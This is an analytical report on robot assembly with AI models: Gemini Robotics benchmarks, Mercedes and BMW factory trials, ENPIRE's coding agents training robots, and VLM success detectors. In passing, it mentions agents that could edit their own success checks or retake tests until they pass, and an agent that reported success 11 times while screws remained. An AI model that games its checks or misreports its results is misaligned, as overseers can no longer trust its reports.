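ER 2 is better at finding the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for filling a cup, but an electric screwdriver running at 300 revolutions per minute turns almost five times in 0.96 seconds. A robot driving screws into a plastic bracket would need a torque sensor to detect when to stop. ER 2 can also read dials, rulers and digital displays from images, but Utomo gives its accuracy as 65.7%, so a motor test should send its readings straight to a computer.

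Google also measured how well ER 2 directs a person or a vision-language-action model (VLA) controlling a robot. According to Utomo, it scored 74.0% when a person teleoperated the robot, 60.0% when a VLA controlled a real robot, and 42.9% when a VLA controlled a simulated one. Utomo suggests that people make up for vague instructions and recover from bad grasps.

If the tasks were the same in each case, better control of the arms could add about 14 percentage points. The other 26 points were lost even when a person controlled the robot. Some of that loss may come from poor planning, and some from the robot's hardware or the awkwardness of operating it.

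### Eleven tasks with hands and grippers

Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the same trained vision-language-action (VLA) model controlled every robot in Google DeepMind's chart. Apptronik's Apollo 2 is a humanoid robot, and the Franka Duo has two arms with a two-finger gripper.

| Robot and end effector | Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
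| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave five-finger hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq two-finger gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
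| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The gripper averaged 81% over its three tasks, and the SharpaWave hand averaged 49% over its five. Utomo concludes that the hand's extra joints made the results worse for fine work. The chart can't show this, because the gripper and the hand were tested on different robots and had no tasks in common. The hand had to turn bulbs and handle floppy bags, while the gripper inserted, sorted and moved things.

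A hand is likely to be harder to control than a gripper, though. A two-finger gripper only opens and closes, and its flat pads keep a rigid part from shifting much. The SharpaWave hand has 22 degrees of freedom (independent movements), which the policy has to coordinate while the fingers hide much of the object from the cameras. But the hand can also roll a part between its fingers or use a tool made for people. A gripper with a few interchangeable tools would probably be enough for the bracket's motor and screws, while fingers would be more useful for threading the wires past the shaft.

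The 89.6% result for precise insertion is encouraging for assembly, but it can't serve as an estimate for the bracket because the chart doesn't give the clearance. A part with 2 millimeters of clearance is much easier to insert than the bracket's motor, which has 0.3 millimeters.

The sample sizes may also have been small. All five results for the SharpaWave hand are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the robot had tried each task 25 times. In that case, the 36% for screwing in a bulb would mean nine successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. The differences between the bag, dustpan and screwing-in results could easily be due to chance, but the gap between screwing in a bulb and unscrewing one, at 92%, is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

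### Why screwing in is harder than unscrewing

Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2* gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the model's new dexterity, although the robot failed at this almost two thirds of the time. Utomo attributes the difference in results between screwing in a bulb and unscrewing one to alignment. The robot has to keep the bulb straight while twisting it in, whereas unscrewing tolerates sloppier movements. The mechanics of a screw thread support this explanation.

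When the robot unscrews a bulb, the socket holds the bulb straight, so the fingers only have to grip it and twist the right way. If they slip, the bulb stays in the socket and the robot can try again.

To screw in a bulb, the robot has to bring it upright to the socket, find the start of the thread, and press lightly while turning. Until the thread catches, the fingers have to keep the bulb straight while twisting it, and these two jobs interfere with each other. If two fingers push on opposite sides of the bulb, 60 millimeters above the socket, and one pushes a newton harder than the other, the difference tips the bulb with a torque of 60 newton-millimeters. A tilted bulb can catch the thread at the wrong angle and jam, and twisting harder only jams it more tightly.

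A hand also can't keep turning in one direction. After perhaps a quarter turn, it has to let go, turn back and take a new grip. When the robot unscrews a bulb, the socket holds the bulb between grips, at least until the last turn. When the robot screws one in, the bulb can tilt or fall at each change of grip if the thread hasn't caught properly.

Suppose a bulb needs two full turns, or eight grips, and each grip is equally likely to fail. If each grip worked 88% of the time, the robot would succeed 36% of the time, because 0.88⁸ ≈ 0.36. A 92% success rate would require each grip to work about 99% of the time. A moderate difference in grip reliability could therefore explain the large difference between the tasks. But many of the failures may happen at the start of the thread, and the chart doesn't break them down by stage.

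The bracket's two screws pose the same problem on a smaller scale, but the robot can drive them without fingers, using an electric screwdriver mounted on its arm. The screwdriver can turn continuously, and its bit helps keep the screw straight. The robot would still have to line up each screw with its hole before the thread caught.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 in two Mercedes-Benz plants

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released a successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable VLA. Two figures that reports often quote together, more than 200 tasks and a 96% success rate, come from separate tests. The headline of Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) combines them into a 96% result in a factory trial on 200 tasks.

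The 200 are different tasks, not attempts, and the 96% applies to a single factory task. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which relays Google DeepMind's announcement, describes the 200 tasks as laboratory tests. They included serving food with tongs, tying a ribbon around a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

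These are relative improvements, as 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) makes clear. An improvement of 100% means that the success rate doubled, for example from 40% to 80%. 智东西 also gives absolute rates for three tasks:

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
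| Brush litter into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

The gains are large, and assembly involves contact-heavy work like closing a lid against resistance. But the November table doesn't directly continue the July chart. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 32% of its dustpan attempts in July, while the November baseline scored 0% with a brush and dustpan. Either the baseline was a different model or the tests differed in some other way.

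Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, another product page, advertises "human-level dexterity" with hands and grippers. In July the company still called this a goal. The robot fails almost half the time with a brush and dustpan, so it hasn't reached human-level dexterity in general, though it may have on some of the other tasks.

The factory trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the matching sequencing container, a task manufacturers call kitting. The planner kept track of the sequence while the VLA controlled the arms and hands, and together they achieved the 96%. In a prototype shop, this would count as fetching and loading, because the robot didn't join the brackets to anything.

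Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials the robots made or how long they ran, as 凤凰网科技 points out. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it would almost certainly be above 94%.

It also isn't clear whether one success means one bracket or a complete set. If the robot placed each bracket correctly 96% of the time, it would get all of a ten-bracket set right in only

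0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

of cases. If 96% of ten-bracket sets were completely right, it must have placed about 99.6% of individual brackets correctly.

The company also did not publish how often people stepped in, one of the figures Le Fil Robotique lists as still needed to judge the system. The 96% would be much less impressive if a worker had to straighten a tangled bracket once a minute. The trial is good evidence that a general-purpose model can do useful work in a real factory, but weak evidence about how much labor it saves.

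Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved performance significantly, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The small drop is a good sign, because moving a policy from a test area to a factory changes the lighting, the bins and the background.

### A long deployment at BMW

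The Californian company Figure ran a much longer deployment of its Figure 02 humanoid robots as part of an 11-month project at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, which went into over 30,000 cars.

The robot picked up the metal parts and placed them in a welding fixture, and conventional industrial arms did the welding. One cycle took 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. Each part had to land within 5 millimeters of its target, and Figure gave a placement success rate of over 99% per shift.

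The totals work out to about 72 parts per hour of running time, or 720 in a ten-hour shift. At exactly 99% accuracy, the robot would misplace about seven parts per shift. Figure's target was zero human interventions per shift, but we can't infer from a target how often people had to pause or reset the robot.

The forearm failed more often than any other hardware. It packs the wrist's motors, electronics and moving cables into a small space, where heat builds up and the cables bend with every movement. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot. A prototype shop that replaced an assembler with such a robot would therefore need someone to repair it.

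The deployment shows that a humanoid robot can repeat one job tens of thousands of times. But that job had a tolerance of 5 millimeters, about 33 times the 0.15 millimeters by which the bracket's motor can be off-center. A fixture also gave the robot a known target, which a prototype shop usually lacks.

### How errors compound over a whole assembly

A success rate that looks high for one step can be far too low for a whole product. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability

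*P* = *pⁿ*

A robot that completed each step correctly 89.6% of the time, the rate Gemini Robotics 2 achieved on precise insertion, would finish about one in nine 20-step products without an error (0.896²⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Retries help a great deal. If the robot can try each failed step once more, the step fails for good only when both attempts fail. Its chance of success becomes

1 − (1 − 0.896)² ≈ 0.989

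and 0.989 to the 20th power is about 0.80. The same calculation for 114 steps, the number of pieces in RoboBuilder's median passing design, shows how quickly the requirements rise:

| Tries allowed per step | All 20 steps succeed | All 114 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 11% | Less than 0.001% |
| Two | 80% | 29% |
| Three | 98% | 88% |

A robot needs a success rate of about 99.9% per piece (the 114th root of 0.9), including any retries, to finish a 114-piece assembly nine times in ten. Blox-Net's robot placed 99.2% of its blocks correctly and could reach 99.9% with one dependable retry per block.

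These results assume that every step has the same success rate and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. They also assume that the robot notices every failure, never mistakes a success for a failure, and damages nothing, so the second try is as likely to work as the first.

Failures that the robot misses or can't undo quickly reduce the benefit. Suppose it can detect and recover from only a share *q* of its failures. Each step then succeeds with probability

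*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

The robot completes all 20 steps 55% of the time when *q* is 80%, but only 31% of the time when *q* is 50%. A more reliable success detector can therefore help as much as a more skillful arm. ER 2 is 82.4% accurate at judging from video whether a task succeeded, and some of its mistakes would be false alarms that make the robot redo good work.

The other assumptions can fail too. If a blob of plastic in the pocket keeps a motor from going in, pushing again won't help, and someone would have to find and remove the blob. In an extreme case, 10.4% of brackets might be defective and the rest go together perfectly. The robot would then complete 89.6% of the products, however many steps each had, and retries wouldn't raise that figure.

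### From a repeated task to a new prototype

The factory results come from robots whose developers prepared them for one job. If the few weeks of training that Cardenas mentioned took three 40-hour weeks, that would be less than five seconds per part over 90,000 parts, but 40 hours per prototype if the robot built only three. A technician could assemble them by hand in far less time.

Without such preparation, the robot has to rely on what it learned from other objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports how well this worked for a 2025 model in the same family. The model's progress score, a measure of how far it got with its tasks, was 0.83 under conditions like those in its training, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its movements. Newer models probably do better, but the reported 96% can't show by how much, because the developers had time to improve the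 model on that task.

A new bracket can be unfamiliar in several ways at once. Its shape may hide the screw holes from the camera, its plastic may be more slippery than the parts used in training, and the motor may need a twist that no earlier task involved. The right order of assembly may also be unknown.

Speed matters less in a prototype shop, so the robot could retry more often than an 84-second production cycle would allow. It could also do general tasks without extra training, such as collecting parts and tools for a technician. Gemini Robotics 2 sorted varied tools into kits 78.9% of the time. A person can correct a missing or misplaced tool in seconds, but a bad insertion might crack the only copy of a part.

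Google DeepMind is also trying to reduce the preparation. Le Fil Robotique describes another model, Gemini 4 Argon, that builds virtual copies of real scenes from video, runs thousands of simulated trials and suggests corrections for the failures. An AI engineer already has an exact 3D model of its bracket, so it could run such trials before the printer finished. The sim-to-real gap would remain.

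A smaller VLA in the Gemini Robotics 2 family can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada. That makes it easier to switch robots, but a prototype shop usually keeps its robot and changes the product. A developer could test how well a model handles new products by giving it 50 newly designed assemblies, with no training on any of them, and recording how many it completes on the first try and how many after retries. For steps that still fail, the robot could practice on the new part, as in ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents run the robot's training.

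## ENPIRE: coding agents teach robots new assembly steps

A robot practicing on a new part usually needs a person to put the parts back after each try, note whether the try worked, and adjust the training program. In June 2026, researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley presented a system that has coding agents do most of this work (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, *ENPIRE*, 2026). They tested it on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position, inserting pins into a box, seating a graphics card in a computer's motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors.

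### Setting up the practice

In the first stage, an agent writes the software that lets a robot practice unattended, and people give the agent feedback. Under the short written instructions for the pin task, a fully inserted pin earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and each try starts with the robot holding a pin over the hole.

The agent sets safety limits that confine the arm to the space and movements the task needs. If the arm crosses a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and ends, and the reset begins. The gripper also closes with limited force, so if a part is misaligned, the robot should stall before breaking anything.

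The agent builds the reset from ready-made tools that find objects in images, track their position and plan movements without collisions. To reset the graphics card, the robot finds the slot, grips the card, checks its hold using the torque in the gripper's motor, pulls the card out and carries it to a starting position. The reset ends just before the hardest part of the task, so the robot spends its practice time on that part. In the pin task, an ordinary program picks up the pin and the robot practises inserting it.

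The agent also writes a success detector. People record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and how fast the detector has to be. The agent then tests different checks on the recordings. For the pins, it settled on combining visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. For a related task, fastening a zip tie, it used two cameras to see whether the strap had passed through the head, because a single view could be misleading.

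People assess the reset and the detector, and the agent revises them. Neither changes after that. An agent that could still edit the detector might raise its success rate by making the check easier to pass.

### Running experiments without people

In the second stage, the agent works alone. It reads research papers, thinks of a change, edits the training code, runs the robot, and studies the videos, movements and scores. It can write the policy as an ordinary program or train a neural network. Training methods include behavior cloning, which teaches the network to copy recorded examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to which of its own tries succeeded.

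The web page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* charts how a team of agents worked on pin insertion. The agents tried 86 ideas in about three hours, and a few accounted for most of the progress. The most useful change to the training kept the network from straying too far from recorded examples, which raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Changing the number of examples the network processed at once added 0.9 points.

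A bigger jump on the chart, 12.5 points, is labeled "Re-evaluate", which apparently means that an agent retested an existing policy and got a better score. If so, luck in testing raised the score more than any single improvement did. BEAR's record measurement benefited from luck in the same way.

ENPIRE guards against lucky scores by requiring 50 successes in a row on pin insertion. The test is demanding, but an agent can keep retaking it until it passes. A policy that succeeds on 97% of insertions would pass about one time in five (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22).

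### What the 99% means

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks including the block, the pins and the zip tie. But they let the robot retry up to eight times and counted all the attempts as one success if one worked.

They don't report how often the first try worked. If the robot had eight tries in total, each with the same independent chance *p* of working, then

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.99

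which gives *p* ≈ 0.44. If the eight retries came on top of a first try, *p* would be about 0.40. A robot that fails more than half of its individual tries could therefore reach 99%. The actual first-try rate may be much higher, or lower still if the robot learns something from each failure.

Retries are reasonable to measure because technicians also pull a part out and try again, and retrying greatly improves a robot's chances of completing a long assembly. But a robot that pushes a motor into a printed pocket at an angle may crack the pocket before it can try again.

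The precision of the pin insertion is also unclear. Xiao and colleagues describe the holes once as 4 millimeters in diameter and once as having a "tight 4mm clearance". They can't both be true, because a gap as wide as the hole would leave no room for a pin. The 4 millimeters is much more likely to be the diameter, but the appendix gives neither the pin's width nor the gap, so we can't tell from this result whether the robot could fit a motor with 0.3 millimeters of clearance.

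Other robots have managed tighter fits. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained insertion policies entirely in simulation and used them on real parts with clearances down to 0.02 millimeters. One policy, trained only on a hexagonal part, succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it hadn't been trained on. If such a policy also worked on a new prototype, nobody would have to teach the robot the insertion step.

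### Two of three agents failed on the real block

The researchers compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (running Kimi K2.6). All three solved the block task in simulation by writing ordinary programs. Codex and Claude Code reached a 95% success rate in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed at the same task on the real robot.

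In the simulator, the same push always moves the block the same way, so an agent can easily tell whether a change to its program helped. On a real table, friction varies from place to place and the arm doesn't follow its commands perfectly, so a better program may score worse than the old one through bad luck. For the later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine programs with trained networks.

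According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, Codex did best in most cases. All three models are several generations old, so the failures are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

A smaller experiment tested how much seeing the robot's camera images helps an agent. On an easier version of the block task, Codex needed 55 minutes when it could view images directly, 72 minutes when it could only read text and write code to analyze the images, and 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate vision model about them. More access to images didn't always help. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), based on 28,000 agent runs in simulation, similarly concludes that agents often have enough information but fail to turn it into the right change to the policy.

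### From one robot to eight

Xiao and colleagues also gave the job to teams of four and eight agents, with one robot per agent. The agents tested different ideas at the same time and copied whatever worked for the others.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Rises from 5 to 16 hours |
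| Inserting pins | Over 90 minutes | About 40 minutes | Rises from over 1.5 to about 5.3 hours |

Eight robots made the work only a little over twice as fast. Each robot stood idle for a larger share of the time because its agent was reading and summarizing what the other agents had done. Token use (tokens are the units of text that language models process and providers charge for) rose much faster than the time fell, especially between four and eight robots.

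A prototype shop would often do better with a single robot that practices overnight. A second or third robot makes sense if one assembly step is delaying the whole project.

### What people still did

| Work | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Building the robot stations and keeping them running | People |
| Describing the task and what counts as success | People |
| Recording successful and failed tries | People |
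| Writing the safety limits, reset and success detector | Agents, with feedback from people |
| Changing the training and choosing experiments | Agents |
| Trying the task | Robots |
| Judging each try | The agent's success detector |
| Resetting | Robots, except perhaps for cutting |

Each of the eight stations has two arms, three or four cameras and a powerful computer. The acknowledgments list five people who operated the fleet, but not how many hours they worked. People may also have supplied demonstrations. The training system has a separate store for human examples, and one of the successful ideas mixed demonstrations into the robot's own practice.

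The cutting task is hard to reset because a robot can't undo a cut. NVIDIA's page shows automatic resets for the block, the pins, the graphics card and the fastening of a zip tie, but none for cutting. A person or machine had to supply a new zip tie for each successful cut, and Xiao and colleagues don't explain how.

Still, ENPIRE removes a lot of tedious work. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots learned to insert plugs and USB connectors from a single example, but people had to label successes by hand during training.

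### The cost of teaching a step that is needed once

The 40- and 90-minute times for pin insertion cover only the second stage. Xiao and colleagues say the first stage has to be done only once, but they don't report how long it took. For a prototype, that time matters more, because only the first stage needs people's attention.

Suppose people spend *S* minutes setting up a new step. By hand the step takes *h* minutes, and each time the robot does it someone still spends *a* minutes loading parts. The robot begins to save labor after

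*N* = *S* / (*h* − *a*)

uses. If the setup takes an hour, pushing the motor into its bracket takes a minute by hand, and loading takes 12 seconds, *N* is 60 / 0.8 = 75. That is better than the 240 brackets needed to justify a fixture and a fixed program, although those covered the whole bracket and this covers a single step. A shop that wants three brackets would still be much better off assembling them by hand.

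Teaching the robot is easier to justify for steps that recur in many prototypes, such as plugging in a certain connector or driving a certain size of screw. An AI engineer could design its prototypes around steps the robot already knows. The reset and the success detector might still need changes whenever the surrounding parts have a new shape.

Practice also wears out parts. Fifty successes in a row require at least 50 insertions, and a printed pocket could be noticeably looser by the end. The AI engineer could print a few spare pockets for practice and keep the real bracket untouched. This uses some plastic and printer time, but little labor.

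Spare parts help less with steps that can't be undone. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that ENPIRE depends on reliable physical resets. A robot can pull out a pin or a graphics card, but it can't undo a glued joint, and driving a screw into plastic cuts a thread that changes the next try. Every practice run on such a step needs new material, and probably someone to load it.

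Better feedback can shorten practice. *Event2Reward* (2026) rewards a robot for making progress as well as for finishing. In a plug-insertion test, the robot reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes, compared with about 45 minutes when it was rewarded only for finishing. This compares one run of each method, so the threefold difference is a rough figure. A person spent about one minute per task marking the important events in the imperfect example recordings.

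### Do skills carry over to related tasks?

Teaching would take less work if a robot that had learned one step needed only a little help with the next. ENPIRE is somewhat encouraging on this point. After the pin task, the agents wrote down what they had learned about training, and agents with access to these notes reached a high success rate on the graphics card. But the notes were advice for the agents, and the robot still had to practice the new task.

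*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well hand skills carry over to related tasks. It has 30 simulated tasks for five-finger hands, grouped into six families. In each family, a policy learns four tasks from 50 demonstrations each and a new one from only eight. For example, a policy that has learned to turn a faucet handle and a coffee machine's knob also has to turn a dishwasher's knob.

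The researchers trained six policies this way. The table gives the best result that any of them achieved in each family.

| Family | Four well-practiced tasks | New task with eight demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning knobs and handles | 60% | 67% |
| Pressing buttons and switches | 45% | 38% |
| Opening, closing and folding hinged objects | 39% | 6% |
| Taking things out of cabinets and drawers or putting them in | 28% | 3% |
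| Assembly | 5% | 2% |
| Arranging and stacking | 3% | 0% |

The best policy across all 30 tasks was π0.5, a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence released in 2025. It succeeded in 24.4% of its tries. No policy averaged more than 15% success on the new tasks.

The assembly tasks included capping a pen and inserting a plug, and the new task was sliding closed scissors into a sheath. The policies rarely succeeded even at the assembly tasks they had 50 demonstrations of, so they had little skill to transfer. Adding the related demonstrations didn't raise π0.5's 1% success rate on the scissors task.

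Related experience helped elsewhere. It raised π0.5's average success rate across the six new tasks from 8.1% to 12.3%. In a separate comparison on five of them, eight demonstrations plus related tasks worked about as well as 16 to 32 demonstrations alone. This could save some recording time, but the resulting policy would still fail most of the time.

These results are a poor guide to what a simpler gripper could do. The policies also only copied demonstrations, whereas ENPIRE's robots reached their high success rates by practicing. Eight recordings and a policy like these aren't enough for a new assembly step. The robot would need practice, a different kind of policy, or a design that makes the step easier.

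### Practicing in a simulated copy

Practice in simulation doesn't wear out parts or require physical resets. In *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person demonstrates a task once on a real robot. A coding agent builds a simulated copy of the scene from the recording, and software checks the copy by replaying the robot's movements in it. Another agent then improves a control program over 100 to 320 simulated tries, using about 30 million tokens per task and robot.

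The finished programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials on four real robots. A humanoid did much worse than the rest, with 13 of 40, because its body shifted whenever its arms moved. People confirmed the definition of success once for each of the eight tasks and had to change it for only one.

A simulated copy can also hide a problem. In one test, Sun and colleagues deliberately set the simulated table 2 centimeters too low. A first attempt at a cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height for the lowered table, so it succeeded in 98% of practice tries and the agent found nothing to fix. In a correct simulation, the resulting program succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time. The replay check flagged the lowered table but missed some errors in object sizes.

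The tasks, such as stacking cups and opening a drawer, also require much less precision than fitting a motor. The demonstration saves no work on a prototype that is built only once, because a person who guides the robot through the assembly has already built it. The method becomes useful when the shop wants more copies or to move the job to another robot.

### Getting it right once

Building a single prototype doesn't require a reliable policy, because the robot only has to succeed once without ruining the parts. An agent may be able to do that by controlling the robot directly.

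In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a robot arm and asked it to open an air fryer, put a banana in and close it again. The agent had no demonstrations or model of the fryer. It first completed the task after about 75 minutes of exploring and controlling the arm step by step. It spent the rest of the nearly three-hour session writing and improving a program to do the task. By the end, the program could do it with an extra object in three and a half minutes. A person reset the scene between runs. If the air fryer had been a prototype, the session could have ended after the first success.

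In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on assembly, with the same type of arm as ENPIRE. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had to fit eight parts together into four pairs. It looked at new camera images after its movements and changed its plan when something went wrong. It succeeded in eight of ten runs, averaging 37 minutes and about $17 of model use. A version that grouped several movements succeeded in all five runs, averaging 7.6 minutes and about $4. People judged the results.

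The researchers also tried ASPIRE, a system in which an agent writes and refines a program before the real job. Its program for the same assembly worked in 20 of 25 simulated runs but in none of 10 real ones. On an easier job with two pairs, it worked in two of five real runs, while the agent controlling the robot directly succeeded in all five.

For the two-pair job, the finished program took 2.9 minutes per successful run, compared with 9.2 minutes for direct control, but preparing it took about 62 minutes. Even if both were equally reliable, the program would save time only from the tenth build onward, since 62 / (9.2 − 2.9) ≈ 9.8.

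Direct control therefore looks like the better choice for a prototype, at least for rigid parts that survive a few failed tries. But in these assembly tests the agent followed a video of a person putting the same parts together. Someone building a new prototype usually has no such video and would have to assemble it by hand to make one. For block structures, Jia and colleagues gave the agent only a picture of the goal, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. An AI engineer could easily produce such a picture from its own design. However, the blocks only had to rest on one another, which is much easier than fitting a motor into a pocket.

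## Judging whether a part fits: cameras, force and touch

ENPIRE's agents wrote their own success detectors, but each one covered a single task and needed people's help. A prototype shop would find a general detector more useful, one that could check whether any new assembly step had worked. The obvious candidate is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images or video.

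### How well models judge from video

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 detectors based on vision-language models (VLMs) on 2,197 recorded robot attempts. Each detector had to decide from the robot's instruction and a video or set of still images whether the attempt had succeeded. The recordings, and the labels used as correct answers, come from 14 public collections, 12 of them made with real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In most of the others, people staged the mistake or altered a recording of a success.

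The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes judged correctly + share of failures judged correctly)

Ordinary accuracy can make a detector look good when it nearly always gives the same answer. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector labels correctly, so random guessing scores 0.50 whatever the mix. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, recognized all 30 failures in one collection but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy there was ½ × (2/30 + 30/30) ≈ 0.53. Its developers had reported 80.6% ordinary accuracy on a test in which almost 80% of the attempts were failures.

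The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Its score depended heavily on what the robot was doing.

| Recordings | Gemini 3 Flash | Best of the 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop tasks with staged failures | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding with low-cost arms | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Assembly and disassembly on a standard test board | 0.60 | 0.60 |

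The last row is the closest to prototype work. It is based on only 124 recordings, so the margin of error is about ±0.09, and even the best detector may have done little better than guessing. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.57 on the same recordings.

To see what a score of 0.77 means in a workshop, suppose a robot places 100 parts, 90 of them well, and the detector correctly judges 77% of the good placements and 77% of the bad ones.

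| | Flagged as bad | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 good placements | 20.7 | 69.3 |
| 10 bad placements | 7.7 | 2.3 |

The detector flags about 28 parts, but only about 8 of them are bad, and it misses about 2 bad parts. At its assembly score of 0.60, it would flag 42 parts, 6 of them bad, and miss 4 bad ones.

These figures assume equal error rates for good and bad placements, which balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee. A detector that recognized 95% of good placements and 59% of bad ones would also score 0.77. It would flag only about 10 parts in total, but it would miss about 4 of the 10 bad placements.

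Real detectors may well lean this way. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected a small share of the models' errors by hand and found that the models usually detected when a robot had picked up the wrong object. They tended to miss a slipping grasp, a gripper that had closed on nothing, or an object released in the wrong place. One model counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another case, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera while two other views showed them still on the table, and the model answered that the robot had succeeded. The researchers also read one model's reasoning, which often mentioned the doubtful detail but still concluded that the robot had succeeded. The inspection was too small and informal to show how common each mistake is.

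Simple remedies helped only a little. Cropping the images to the area that mattered raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.77 to 0.80 and its assembly score from 0.57 to 0.59. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.55 on assembly. Longer reasoning probably wouldn't help much either, since one model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Zooming in is more useful when the evidence is plainly visible. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) report that an earlier version of Google DeepMind's planner read 86% of instruments correctly, and 93% when it could zoom in and run calculations.

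Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may judge better. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 scores 82.4% on success detection, but that figure comes from a different test and appears to be ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show that ER 2 would beat 0.77 on FailBench. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 now works from raw video instead of snapshots, to catch slips and misalignments during a task, and that it can verify, for example, that a light bulb has been tightened. Google DeepMind gives no separate figure for tight-fitting parts. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which seems to rule out using it to approve a jet engine for its first run.

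### When a robot relies on a poor judge

In a 20-step assembly that goes perfectly, a detector that flags 23% of good steps would raise four or five false alarms, and each could mean pulling a well-seated motor back out. Li and colleagues describe a study of simulated tasks in which even a detector that caught every failure instantly helped only if its false-alarm rate stayed within 2% to 3%. Above that, the harm from unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit of catching failures.

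Missed failures can do more damage because later steps build on them. Li and colleagues found that learned judges tend to accept failures as successes in studies that report the direction of the errors. One VLM judge passed 61 of 101 failed runs. In a trial on a machine for taking apart electric-car batteries, an agent kept its own list of removed screws. It failed a harder task 13 times, and in 11 of those failures it reported success when screws on its list were still in the battery.

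A judge that was adequate at first can also become less useful as the robot improves. In one simulated study, tuning a robot's controller raised its success rate from 67% to 97%. In some of the remaining failures, the object hung in the air instead of resting in its tray. The judge accepted 31% of such failures before the tuning and 50% afterward. More of the objects now hung below the tray's rim, where the judge rarely detected the gap beneath them.

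Coding agents that write their own detectors face the same risk if they have too few examples. Li and colleagues describe an agent that calibrated a detector on 16 simulated attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong.

Models that judge success from video do much better in familiar settings. One model that Li and colleagues describe reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings when both the type of robot arm and the environment had appeared in its training data. Another, trained to judge gear insertion, still scored about 90% when the camera filmed from a new angle. So a camera can be enough for some assembly steps once a model has learned what success looks like in that setting. A prototype shop could keep its cameras and lighting constant, but its parts would keep changing.

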